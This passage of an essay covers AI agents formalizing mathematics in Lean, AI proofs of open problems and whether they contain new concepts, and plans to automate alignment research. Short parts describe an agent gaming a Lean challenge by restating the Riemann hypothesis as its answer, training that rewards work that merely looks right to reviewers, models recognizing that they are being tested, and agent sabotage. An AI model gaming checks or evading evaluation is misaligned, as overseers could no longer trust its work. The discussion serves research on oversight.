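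Nearly all these figures are for theorem statements, most of which can use existing Mathlib definitions. Much less is known about how often agents get new definitions wrong. The only dedicated benchmark Min and colleagues found contains 86 definitions.

### What Lean can certify

Jana and colleagues list four things that a formal version of a theorem and its proof should achieve:

- *Type-correctness* means that Lean accepts the code.
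- *Completeness* means that the proof has no gaps marked with a placeholder.
- *Semantic correctness* means that the formal theorem is the same as the original, under the same definitions.
- *Proof faithfulness* means that the formal proof follows the original argument.

Lean checks that code is type-correct and that its proofs are complete. To judge whether the definitions and theorems mean what was intended, or whether a formal proof follows the written one, someone has to compare the code with ordinary mathematical writing, and no program can do this reliably in every case.

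Even when a correct formal version exists to compare against, the comparison is hard to automate. Having Lean prove that each version implies the other is not enough, because any two true theorems imply each other if the proof can use the rest of mathematics. This test would treat 1 + 1 = 2 as equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem. Min and colleagues describe a checker that avoids most of these false matches by allowing only simple proof methods. When it reports a match, it is right 98% of the time, but it misses more than half of the real matches.

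### Ways of catching a wrong definition

The most reliable remedy is for a person to write the final statement in a trusted file, leaving the proof blank, and for an agent to supply the proof in a separate file. Comparator, a program from Lean's developers, checks that both files state the same theorem with the same definitions, and that the proof adds no unapproved axioms. Palomar, a registry of Lean-checked mathematics, gives contributors a template that works the same way, with a short statement file for readers to audit.

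A proof checker is not enough if the agent has to supply a definition that appears in the statement being proved. Comparator's documentation gives the example of a challenge that asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The agent is supposed to fill in a blank with "true" or "false" and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to its answer. It can cheat by filling in the blank with the Riemann hypothesis, which is equivalent to itself. The documentation therefore says that another verifier, possibly a person, must always check such answers.

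We can also test a definition by trying to prove statements that should follow from it but might not if it were wrong. A definition of primality should let us prove that 2 is prime, that 4 is not, and that there are infinitely many primes. Trying to prove that 2 is prime would have exposed the error in the Isabelle definition immediately. Quadratic reciprocity should also follow, but it was useless as a test because any claim about all primes is automatically true when no number meets the definition.

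*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) automates some of this. One of its programs looks for assumptions that contradict each other, and it found a subtle error that none of the other methods caught. But on the *Beyond Compilation* data, 10 of its 23 alerts were false alarms. A numerical check raised 76 alerts on the same data with no false alarms. In 37 of these cases, the error was in the source. One was a false bound on an approximation, which the model had translated faithfully.

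Tau Ceti, the AI-written library, is a much larger test of the same approach. Its developers call AI-written definitions "a priori, untrustworthy" and expect to gain confidence in them as agents prove more theorems that use them and connect them with other areas of mathematics. Mathematicians come to trust new theories in much the same way. But an error can stay hidden until someone needs the case it affects, and by then a lot of other code may depend on it.

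Agents can review definitions and statements directly. In *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), before other agents start work on the proofs, a reviewer agent compares each final theorem with the statement that people supplied. The reviewer can't edit anything, so it has to report a mismatch for another agent to fix. The system formalized all seven target theorems from two research papers. However, different language models often make the same mistakes, which weakens this approach. In *Beyond Compilation*, Gemini accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so adding it as a second judge rarely changed the result.

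The remaining option is human review. Patel and colleagues' tool for formalizing papers lets only a mathematician mark a result as "audited", and it removes the mark if anything the result depends on changes. People aren't perfect judges either. In the *Beyond Compilation* audits, pairs of human reviewers agreed on between 76% and 91% of cases. The bigger problem is that a few people can't read millions of lines of code.

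### Why some wrong definitions do no harm

The theorem that the square root of 2 is irrational can be stated as the claim that no positive whole numbers a and b satisfy a² = 2 × b². The usual proof shows that a must be even, so a = 2 × m for some whole number m, and then uses m to show that b is even too.

Suppose an agent uses the faulty definition from earlier, under which a number is even if it is twice some real number. It can easily prove that a is even, but the next step requires m to be a whole number, which the definition doesn't guarantee. The agent will get stuck until it corrects the definition or finds another route. If it completes the proof, the theorem is right, because its statement involves only whole numbers, multiplication and equality.

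Any intermediate definition in a formal proof is an abbreviation, so we could replace it with its full text everywhere and get a longer proof of the same theorem. A bad definition of this kind can waste an agent's time, but it can't make a false theorem provable. This is why one trusted line was enough for Fermat's Last Theorem.

Ilin and Nugent (2026) relied on this in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, where they had Claude Code formalize Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a result in algebraic geometry. They wrote the statement themselves using only Mathlib's definitions, so the agent could not make the theorem trivial by redefining its terms. The agent completed the proof in nine working days and introduced 62 definitions of its own. The expert reviewer judged that it had done only one of them properly, but the theorem was still correct.

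The problems start when someone reuses the definitions. Under the faulty definition of primality, no number is prime, so an agent could "disprove" Goldbach's conjecture in a few lines by showing that 4 is not the sum of two primes. Lean would accept the proof. The definition is now part of the theorem's statement, so replacing it would change what the theorem means.

A definition can also be correct but hard to reuse, which was the main complaint about the other 61. For example, the agent defined a construction for only one kind of algebraic object, although it makes sense for many others. Anyone who needs the general version would have to build it, show how the two versions are related, and transfer every useful theorem to it. Ilin and Nugent say this can be harder than starting again.

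After the review, the agent made all the specific changes to theorem statements the expert had asked for, but its definitions did not noticeably improve. It did somewhat better when asked to write basic results about one particular concept, so detailed instructions may help. This was a single project from spring 2026, and one of the two authors did the review. Still, the result suggests that choosing good definitions was harder for the agent than proving things about them.

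### Mathlib's reviewers and the alternatives

Mathlib deals with this through human review. Its volunteer maintainers must approve every contribution, and they expect definitions to be general and to fit the rest of the library. Just under 2,000 proposed changes were open in September 2025, according to the Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib*. Ilin (2026) says in *Lean Pool* that strict human review is why the library grows only at a steady rate while AI systems produce formal proofs faster and faster.

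Mathlib allows AI-written code, but contributors must disclose which tools they used and how, understand everything the AI wrote, and be able to vouch for it. The guide says that as of March 2026, AI-written code falls short of Mathlib's standards "by a large margin". It tells people who don't want to learn to write Lean themselves that their contributions would take more of the maintainers' effort than they are worth. The Fermat proof, written five months after that assessment, also fell short of Mathlib's standards.

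One response is to give up on human review. *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, a blog post by thequantummilkman, quotes a proposal by Morrison and Johan Commelin for a library that would accept any contribution from an approved account if it passed automated checks. The library would delete any file that stopped working when Lean changed.

Lean Pool is a more ambitious effort in which AI agents find completed formalization projects, add them to an archive and keep them working. When Ilin described it, the archive had 211 projects and about 3.2 million lines. People wrote 70 of the projects, AI wrote 102, and both contributed to the other 39. One Lean update broke 97 of the 191 projects then in the archive, but the whole archive compiled again after the agents' repairs and some further work.

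Language models also check whether new projects' statements match what their authors say they proved. These reviews have caught mismatched statements, incomplete results and duplicate definitions, but nobody has independently measured how accurate they are. The median cost of a review rose from about 20 cents in the original service to the equivalent of $89 in a newer version, which the project later paused.

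Most Lean Pool projects are independent of each other, which limits the damage from a bad definition. Tau Ceti is meant to be a single library whose parts build on each other, so an error could spread further. This difference may shrink, because some Lean Pool projects have begun to reuse earlier ones. Tau Ceti uses AI reviewers too, which have human-written instructions to look for misformalizations and empty statements.

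### Fields without a final statement to trust

Other fields sometimes have an equivalent of a trusted final statement. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to prevent sudden deaths. A large trial found more deaths among the patients taking the drugs. If the trial had measured only heartbeats, the drugs would have looked successful. Because nobody disputed what counted as a death, the trial could show that irregular heartbeats were a bad stand-in for the risk of dying.

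If a field has no measure, such as a count of deaths, that can reveal a wrong definition, somebody has to judge each definition, because any of them may end up in a conclusion. The designers of an honesty test for language models, for example, may have no such measure to show them that they have defined a lie wrongly.

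## Whether AI proofs of open problems have needed new concepts

Agents that formalize a known theorem can follow a human proof. An open problem has an agreed statement but no known proof, so the solver must also find the argument. In the second half of 2026, AI systems solved open problems at an unprecedented rate, which is the strongest evidence against the view that machines only fill in easy lemmas. It is less clear whether any of their solutions contains a new concept.

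### How many problems, and what kind

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, then counted how many had fallen. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 fell in the six months before December 2026. That is more than fell from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. Some of the recent solutions came from AI systems and others from people with heavy AI help. Mentions measure fame rather than depth, but a famous open problem is usually one that many good mathematicians have tried and failed to solve.

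djbinder found no evidence that AI systems are mainly good at finding counterexamples, which a fast, patient searcher can sometimes hit on without understanding much about the subject. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports almost the same share, 78 out of 372, for the results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. Most AI results are therefore general proofs, but a general proof can also come from recombining known methods, so these figures don't show whether the systems found new concepts.

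According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, which means the model produced nothing publishable on roughly nine in ten. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. About 42% came with complete Lean proofs. OpenAI withdrew three of the results within days, and *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026) describes most of the preprints as unreadable.

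The release is also a poor record of where the ideas came from. OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. For the rest, mathematicians have to work out from the finished proof which parts they have seen before.

### How concepts grow out of proofs

The best-known account of where mathematical concepts come from is *Proofs and Refutations*, which the philosopher Imre Lakatos first published as a series of essays in 1963 and 1964. It is written as a classroom discussion about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. The discussion starts from the claim that a polyhedron's Euler characteristic, the number of corners minus edges plus faces, is always 2.

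The teacher offers a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy. If a cube is hollow and made of thin rubber, we can cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on a table. With one face gone, the total should now be 1. Next, we draw diagonals across the faces until only triangles are left. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. We then remove the triangles one at a time from the outside. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face, so the total still doesn't change. A single triangle remains, for which 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

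One student objects that removing a triangle from the middle takes away a face but no edges, which changes the total. This refutes a step of the proof but not the theorem, and the teacher can repair the step by specifying which triangles to remove. Another student gives a counterexample to the theorem itself, a solid shaped like a picture frame. It has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, so the total is 0.

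Some of the class want to save the theorem by declaring that a picture frame isn't a real polyhedron. Lakatos calls this "monster-barring". A more useful response is to find the step in the proof that fails. If you cut one face out of the picture frame, you still can't stretch the rest flat. The class can therefore restrict the theorem to solids that do flatten this way, which Lakatos calls simple polyhedra. Nobody would have had a reason to define them before trying to prove the theorem.

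His other main example is uniform convergence. In 1821 Cauchy published a proof that if you add up infinitely many continuous functions and the sum exists everywhere, the sum is continuous, but there were counterexamples. In 1847 Philipp Seidel found the proof's hidden assumption, which is that the sum has to converge at a comparable rate everywhere. That condition became a standard concept of analysis.

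On Lakatos's account, a system that attempts thousands of proofs should be well placed to find concepts, because it will keep running into failures like these. But it still has to notice when a failure points to a concept worth keeping.

Douglas Lenat's program AM, described in his 1976 Stanford thesis, searched for new concepts without proving anything. It started with about 115 simple concepts, mostly about sets, and some 250 rules of thumb for making new ones and judging which were interesting. It wrote each concept as a short program and produced others by altering the code. For example, once AM had the concept of a number's divisors, a rule for examining extreme cases led it to numbers with exactly two divisors, the primes, which turned out to be interesting. AM later conjectured that every whole number has a unique factorization into primes, and also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture.

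In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that Lenat's description of AM didn't match what its code did, so it was hard to tell how much the general rules had contributed. The same year, Lenat and John Seely Brown attributed AM's early success to Lisp, the programming language in which it wrote its concepts. Elementary mathematics has very short definitions in Lisp, so a small random change to one definition often produced another that meant something. As AM moved further from its starting point, the definitions got longer and the changes stopped producing anything useful. Lenat had also watched the output and named concepts he recognized.

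AM did produce one idea that was new to Lenat: numbers, such as 12, that have more divisors than any smaller number. He later learned that Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied them in 1915.

### A test for an invented concept

AM's history suggests three tests for a concept that a machine seems to have invented. First, the idea must not appear in the earlier literature under any name. Second, people should be able to state it apart from the proof in which it first appeared, as they can with uniform convergence. The third test is the hardest to meet: others must adopt the concept for problems it wasn't built for, because it shortens their proofs or helps them see why something is true.

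In a formal library, one could partly measure a new concept's usefulness by writing its definition out in full wherever later proofs use it and seeing how much longer they become. Hausdorff's definition of open sets would score extremely high, while a label that saves a few lines in a single proof would score low. Counting only how often a definition is used could mislead, since code can come to rely on a definition just because it is available, as happened with a duplicate definition in Meta's combinatorics project.

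### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function is a function of complex numbers, and the points where it equals zero control how irregularly the primes are spread. A zero with real part β can make the best estimate of the number of primes below x wrong by roughly x^β. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros relevant here have real part ½. If he was right, the estimate for the primes below 10⁸⁰, of which there are about 5 × 10⁷⁷, is off by only around 10⁴⁰, ignoring smaller factors.

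Before the proof in November 2026, AI systems produced two partial results, and we know more about how those worked.

The first proof came in August, when an unreleased version of Claude showed that at least 67.2% of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the critical line, where the Riemann hypothesis places them all. Mathematicians had previously proved this for at least 41.6%. Anthropic reports that Claude tried 650 ideas without success, and then about 60 subagents worked on the problem for a day and a half. A staff member who isn't a mathematician mostly sent encouragement. The successful argument combined a 2000 paper by Bombieri with recent work that lets mathematicians use Hugh Montgomery's 1973 techniques without assuming the Riemann hypothesis.

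The connecting step was an inequality that gives a lower bound on the number of nonzero eigenvalues of a certain expression, using only their sum and the sum of their squares. Inequalities of this kind are elementary. If some numbers add up to 10 and their squares add up to 20, for instance, at least five of the numbers must be nonzero. Claude contributed the idea of treating the zeros on the line and the zeros off it together in one such expression. This is a good new combination of known tools. But the number theorist James Maynard told Scientific American that "there is no pathway for any of these approaches" to the hypothesis itself.

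#### A problem that looked deeper than it was

The second result, part of OpenAI's October release, is known as the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Nobody had been able to rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, so the estimate for primes below 10⁸⁰ is off by at most about 10⁷⁰, again ignoring smaller factors. This is far weaker than Riemann's conjecture, but Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University thinks most consequences of the full hypothesis follow from the weaker result.

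Human experts have studied this proof closely. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts, but that this one needed none. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who had pioneered some of the proof's techniques with Radziwiłł, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

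Experts had thought the problem needed a new idea, but it turned out to need only a difficult application of existing ones. This weakens any argument that a problem must be beyond AI agents because it seems to need a new idea. People may have been unable to see how far the existing ideas could go.

Other proofs in the release show the same pattern. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes his trick of replacing a manifold (a curved space of any dimension) with an object from another branch of mathematics. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work. He then found the trick and both papers in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative", although the idea they applied was his.

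Other researchers quickly took up the quasi-Riemann argument, and three papers building on it appeared in October. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) keeps the original formulas and moves the boundary slightly below the original 7/8 (0.875). *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) also lowers the boundary, though it stays above 0.87. *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke $L$-functions over number fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) extends the result to more general number systems.

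So the method meets the requirement that others adopt it, even though it contains no new concept. AI systems did some of this follow-up work. OpenAI's Codex helped search for the improved bounds in the first of these papers. *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using $\mathbb Q[i]$* (2026) gives a different proof of a weaker bound. Its author supplied the idea, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first proof, and the author then improved it. Now that a model can rework an argument on request, fast follow-up work is weaker evidence that people found the idea illuminating.

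#### The full proof

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an internal Claude model. The proof also covers the generalized version, which makes the same claim about a large family of related functions (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, which the Lean and Mathlib communities checked within a day.

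Nobody has yet produced a version of the proof that people can follow. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt ran to more than 250,000 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

It is therefore too early to say whether the key step was a new concept, a combination of known tools or an enormous calculation. The length doesn't settle the question, because seventeen million lines could contain a short idea and a lot of groundwork, or no short idea at all. The agents' proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was also enormous, and its ideas fit into a published exposition and the literature behind it.

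De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, say that an argument that gives people no understanding shouldn't count as a proof. This is mostly a dispute about the word "proof", because the theorem is true either way. But they have a point about concepts, since mathematicians can't adopt an idea they can't find. Terence Tao has urged mathematicians to put more effort into what he calls canonicalization, in which a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". If the Riemann proof contains a new concept, this work would uncover it.

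### Local smoothing and Yang–Mills theory

Later in October, OpenAI announced a second group of results, including a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A wave can concentrate at a single point for a moment, but it can't keep doing so. The conjecture specifies how much smoother the wave must be when averaged over time than at a single moment.

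The result also settles two other famous problems in every dimension, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture. The Kakeya conjecture concerns how little room you need to turn a needle to point in every direction, and human mathematicians did not settle the three-dimensional case until 2025. The model found the proof on 18 October and had a Lean version the next day.

Mathematicians had already shown that local smoothing would imply the other two conjectures, so they had done the conceptual work of identifying one statement that controls several others. The model then proved that statement. Its proof may contain new ideas, but judging its novelty fairly depends on work by outside experts. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave each of its main discoveries a team of such experts to explain the proof in terms people can understand and trace the earlier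 work it uses.

OpenAI's physics result concerns Yang-Mills theories, which Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills first wrote down in 1954 (4gravitons, *Yang-Mills Exists*, 2026). Physicists use one such theory to describe the strong nuclear force, but nobody had proved that the quantum version makes mathematical sense in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. OpenAI's model proved that it does, for the theory without matter. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, showing that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero, was still open in late November.

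Five experts, chaired by David Gross, reviewed the proof. A computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid, so they say in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI had offered a formal theorem as the test of its claim. The committee found this theorem slightly too weak to establish that the model's construction was Yang–Mills theory, so it wrote stronger tests, and the construction passed them.

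The model had therefore built the right object, but people had to specify what would show that it was right. This is the same difficulty as judging a formal definition, and it arose in a problem that mathematicians and physicists had been discussing for decades.

Douglas and colleagues also say that OpenAI's material does not properly credit the earlier work on which the construction rests. They don't say how much of the argument comes from that work, but their criticism implies that people had already found at least some of the ideas, and that anyone who judged the proof's originality from its citations would have thought it more original than it was.

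*Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026), a related paper from the same autumn, deals with a two-dimensional theory that includes matter. As in earlier AI-assisted work, the main ideas came from the human authors, who had them by February 2026 and report that they used no AI to generate new ones. Near the end of the project, they had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol prove seven technical lemmas and propositions.

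### A repaired proof in group theory

The new proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem came out of Axiom's project to formalize the classification of finite simple groups. We can say exactly what was wrong with the human argument, and the theorem is short enough to explain here.

Some subgroups are *normal*, meaning that the whole group can be broken down along them. For any finite group G of symmetries, let O(G) be its largest normal subgroup with an odd number of members. An involution is a symmetry t, other than "do nothing", that cancels out when done twice. Its centralizer C is the set of symmetries in G that commute with t. G is unbalanced if it has an involution t for which O(C) isn't contained in O(G) (Cook, 2026, *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*).

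For example, the rearrangements of seven cards that use an even number of swaps form a simple group, so its O(G) contains only "do nothing". Let t swap card 1 with card 2 and card 3 with card 4. Cycling cards 5, 6 and 7 in either direction doesn't affect the cards t moves, so both cycles belong to t's centralizer. Together with "do nothing", they form a normal subgroup of the centralizer with three members. The centralizer therefore has an odd part that doesn't come from the whole group, which makes the group unbalanced.

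Odd parts like this one get in the way of Brauer's strategy of studying the centralizers of involutions. The Unbalanced Group Theorem identifies the groups that can have them. Its proof, published in 1986, relies on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is still true, and Axiom's paper gives a new proof.

This closely resembles the case of the student who removed a triangle from the middle. The counterexamples refuted a step in the proof but not the theorem, and the repair reached the same conclusion another way. The terms in the theorem didn't change. A new theorem doesn't have to contain a new concept, so the group-theory result that Axiom reported doesn't by itself meet the test either. Engineers and mathematicians also directed the agents, so it is hard to credit the work to the people or the agents alone.

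### Records that rest on an older idea

The search for elliptic curves of high rank is a simpler case. An elliptic curve can have infinitely many rational solutions (whole numbers or fractions), and you can combine two solutions to get a third. The rank is the number of independent solutions you need to generate all the rest, apart from a finite number. Mathematicians don't know whether ranks have an upper limit.

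Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank for an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) traces the technique behind them to Noam Elkies, who pioneered it in 2006. The AI systems helped carry out a human idea more effectively. The curves are impressive, but describing them requires no new concept, and they don't settle whether ranks have a limit.

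### The closest candidates

Three other results from 2026 come nearer to meeting the test.

In May, OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős had posed the problem in 1946. A week later, according to The Decoder, human researchers adapted the proof's core technique to disprove another major conjecture. This is the clearest case of people applying an AI's idea to a problem other than the one it was developed for. However, they adopted a proof technique, which can spread without giving anyone a new concept. The evidence for a new concept would be stronger if later papers named and defined the idea, then used it to prove results unrelated to either conjecture.

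In another case, an AI system found an object that an influential 1996 paper had said couldn't exist. Mathematicians now think the paper was wrong. One of them, Engel, told Quanta Magazine that he expects a "little bit of a zoo" as people generalize the construction. Lakatos called such counterexamples monsters, and mathematicians will have to decide how to classify this one and its relatives. They already had the concept that the object falls under, since the 1996 paper used it to rule the object out. Any new concept would come from generalizing the construction.

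The best candidate for something conceptually new is in OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002. In a unique game, you colour the points of a network. Once you colour one end of a link, the link's rule allows exactly one colour at the other end. It is easy to check whether you can obey every rule, because you can pick a colour for one point and follow the links. But Khot conjectured that no efficient method can distinguish networks where you can obey nearly all the rules from networks where you can obey hardly any, unless a large class of other hard problems is easy too.

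Proofs in this area often encode each colour as a long string of bits, designed so that reading only a few bits shows whether the string is a valid encoding. The usual choice, the long code, lists the answers to every possible yes-or-no question about the colour, which takes 8 bits for three colours and 1,024 for ten.

OpenAI's proof uses neither the long code nor the short code, a more compact relative. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards proving the conjecture for many years, wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction. Aaronson (2026) published her messages in *The Mathocalypse* the day after the release. Moshkovitz found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help, and she had to ask GPT-6 Astra to assemble one of its main claims from scattered pieces.

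If her first impression is right, the code is new, as the test requires. It might also be possible to define it separately from the proof, since a code is an object in its own right. There is no sign yet that anyone has used it for anything else or that it shortens other proofs, so no 2026 result clearly meets the whole test.

That is weak evidence that machines can't invent concepts. All these results are less than a year old, and mathematicians took 26 years to get from Cauchy's faulty theorem to Seidel's diagnosis. OpenAI also chose problems with precise statements and published whatever solved them, so its model may have had little reason to make its ideas reusable. Moshkovitz suspects the conjecture may also have a proof that uses the half-space code, which she considers more natural. If someone finds that proof, mathematicians may no longer need the machine's code.

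## The plans for automating alignment research and the arguments about them

Mathematicians can take years to decide whether a machine's new construction is a useful concept. AI companies that want agents to do alignment research will have to judge the agents' ideas much sooner, and they have no proof assistant to check most of them.

### What the companies plan

OpenAI published an early version of the plan in July 2023. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led a new "superalignment" team, which aimed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then and set a four-year deadline. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike, who soon joined Anthropic, said the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed.

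OpenAI now treats alignment as one job for a more general system. According to its *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company has met its goal of building an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects that it could work on alignment too. The company also says it can't assume that progress on alignment and safety will keep pace.

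People still direct much of the work. In mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organization worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. But when agents recently succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had stepped in at least once more than half the time. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. That share could understate the agents' role in planning, since a decision takes fewer words than the code that carries it out, but OpenAI says people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

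Anthropic has built agents specifically for alignment. Its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) is about whether models that already help develop their successors can also help align them. By August the company had agents that each tried to fix one measurable failure, and it thinks automating some of its models' alignment training "could become practical in the near term". Anthropic has also set itself safety goals with deadlines. It finished one of these, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards on biological weapons, ahead of a January 2027 deadline.

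Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan relies on "amplified oversight", in which AI systems help people judge the work of other AI systems.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute describe how a plan like this would run over several generations of AI. At first, agents run experiments while people choose the directions and decide what the results mean. Agents and people together estimate how likely it is that the next generation secretly pursues goals of its own. If the estimate is low enough, the company puts that generation to work, and it helps assess the one after. Later, agents also invent the measures and write more of the safety assessments, and people review the results much as a research funder would. The hope is that each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, so that the agents and people assessing it are never too far behind.

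### Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith made a detailed case in 2025 that something like this could work. It comes down to four premises:

1. Agents can do the alignment research that people can check by experiment or formal proof.
2. A large amount of that research would give us better ways of evaluating the rest.
3. With better evaluation, we could trust agents to do conceptual alignment research, which people can judge only by thinking it through.
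4. There is enough time to do this.

Carlsmith doesn't claim that all four are true, only that "we have a real shot". His target is also fairly modest. He wants an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts. Such an AI could then help people work out how to align much more capable systems.

Carlsmith argues that building an AI to do conceptual research without first doing much of that research need not be circular, since people might similarly build an AI physicist without doing much physics. That seems right as long as they can tell good physics from bad, so most of his argument is about evaluation. Deliberate sabotage by agents is a separate problem, which Bowkis and colleagues set aside and Carlsmith discusses on its own.

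### Research that people can check

Premise 1 has the most support. Alignment experiments run at computer speed, and researchers can inspect and change the internals of the models they study, which neuroscientists can rarely do with brains. In one of Carlsmith's examples, researchers trained language models to write insecure code, and the models began to behave badly in other ways too. Repeating that experiment doesn't require settling a philosophical question. Companies also have commercial reasons to get better at evaluating AI work in fields such as biology, and Carlsmith expects some of those methods to carry over to alignment.

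Since then, agents have improved scores on several alignment benchmarks. Anthropic argues that such work is comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". That is a good answer to the worry that an agent might persuade its reviewers to accept a bad fix, but people can still make mistakes in choosing the benchmark. Anthropic calls its evaluations "only proxies for real-world misalignment", and it did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

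Even tasks that look clear-cut involve judgement. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an agent searching for ways to make a model misbehave has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the test and how to interpret an ambiguous response. A person who reads only the final score won't see most of these decisions.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, thought it underestimated how much conceptual thinking ordinary science needs. His example was a neurotransmitter experiment that gave the same wrong answer every time because it measured something else. Carlsmith replied that his categories depend on how people evaluate a claim, not on the thinking that produced it. If an AI suggested that the experiment was measuring the wrong thing, biologists could probably test the suggestion.

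This supports the premise but also shows how much the premise leaves out. The biologists can run their test only after someone has the suspicion, and an agent earns no reward on a benchmark for suspecting that the benchmark is wrong. Agents may therefore be very good at improving a given measure but much less useful for discovering that it's the wrong one.

### Using that research to evaluate the rest

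Carlsmith thinks people will need to judge research done by AIs both by checking the work itself and by looking at who produced it and how. For example, most people can't tell whether a string theory textbook makes sense by reading it, but they can find out who wrote it and how carefully the author works. He also thinks agents could run large numbers of experiments to improve both kinds of evaluation.

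AI systems can help people understand work that is too hard for them. They might break it into smaller parts, or two systems might argue about it in front of a human judge. To test such a method, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether the method helps those people find the mistakes.

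The second requires knowing how an AI behaves on work that nobody can check. Suppose people can judge answers to physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train an AI on level 1 and see how well it does on level 2, as evidence of how it might do on level 3. They can also examine the AI's internal activity for signs of whether it is really trying to get the right answer.

Bowkis and colleagues recommend some very similar experiments, so there is little disagreement about whether to run them. But nearly all of them need a known answer to compare against, and Carlsmith accepts that this makes them harder to run in fields like philosophy. He suggests using narrow questions where philosophers agree on what counts as a good argument, even if they disagree about the larger issue. For forecasting, he suggests simulated societies, where researchers can run the simulation forward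 and see which predictions come true.

These are good ideas, but they may show that the methods don't work very well. Carlsmith himself doubts that a huge team of ordinary online workers could judge new research in string theory, even after listening to AI systems debate it. Learning that a method fails would still be useful, because a company would then know not to rely on it. So premise 2 is fairly safe if it only means that agents could measure how good our evaluation methods are. It is much less certain that any amount of this work would make those methods good enough for premise 3.

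### Trusting agents with conceptual research

Bowkis and colleagues' objection applies to agents that honestly try to do good work. They worry about tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding how much an honesty test shows about a much more capable system. If people train agents on these judgements, the agents will learn the same mistakes.

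Human researchers make mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons why agents' errors may be harder to catch.

The first is that training rewards work that looks right to reviewers. If reviewers catch nearly every arithmetic slip but hardly ever notice a bad assumption, an agent that learns from their objections will stop making slips but keep making bad assumptions. Its work will contain fewer errors, but the reviewers will miss most of those that remain.

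Agents may also make mistakes that no person would. An agent testing whether a model behaves deceptively might name the file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model that it is being tested. That mistake is easy to fix once someone notices it, but models can also pick up subtle clues about who wrote a text, so a model might recognize a test from something a human reviewer would never think to check.

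Third, some solutions may rest on arguments that people can't follow. Mathematicians are already in roughly this position with the November 2026 proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, but they can accept the theorem because Lean checked every step. A safety argument of that length would have no such checker.

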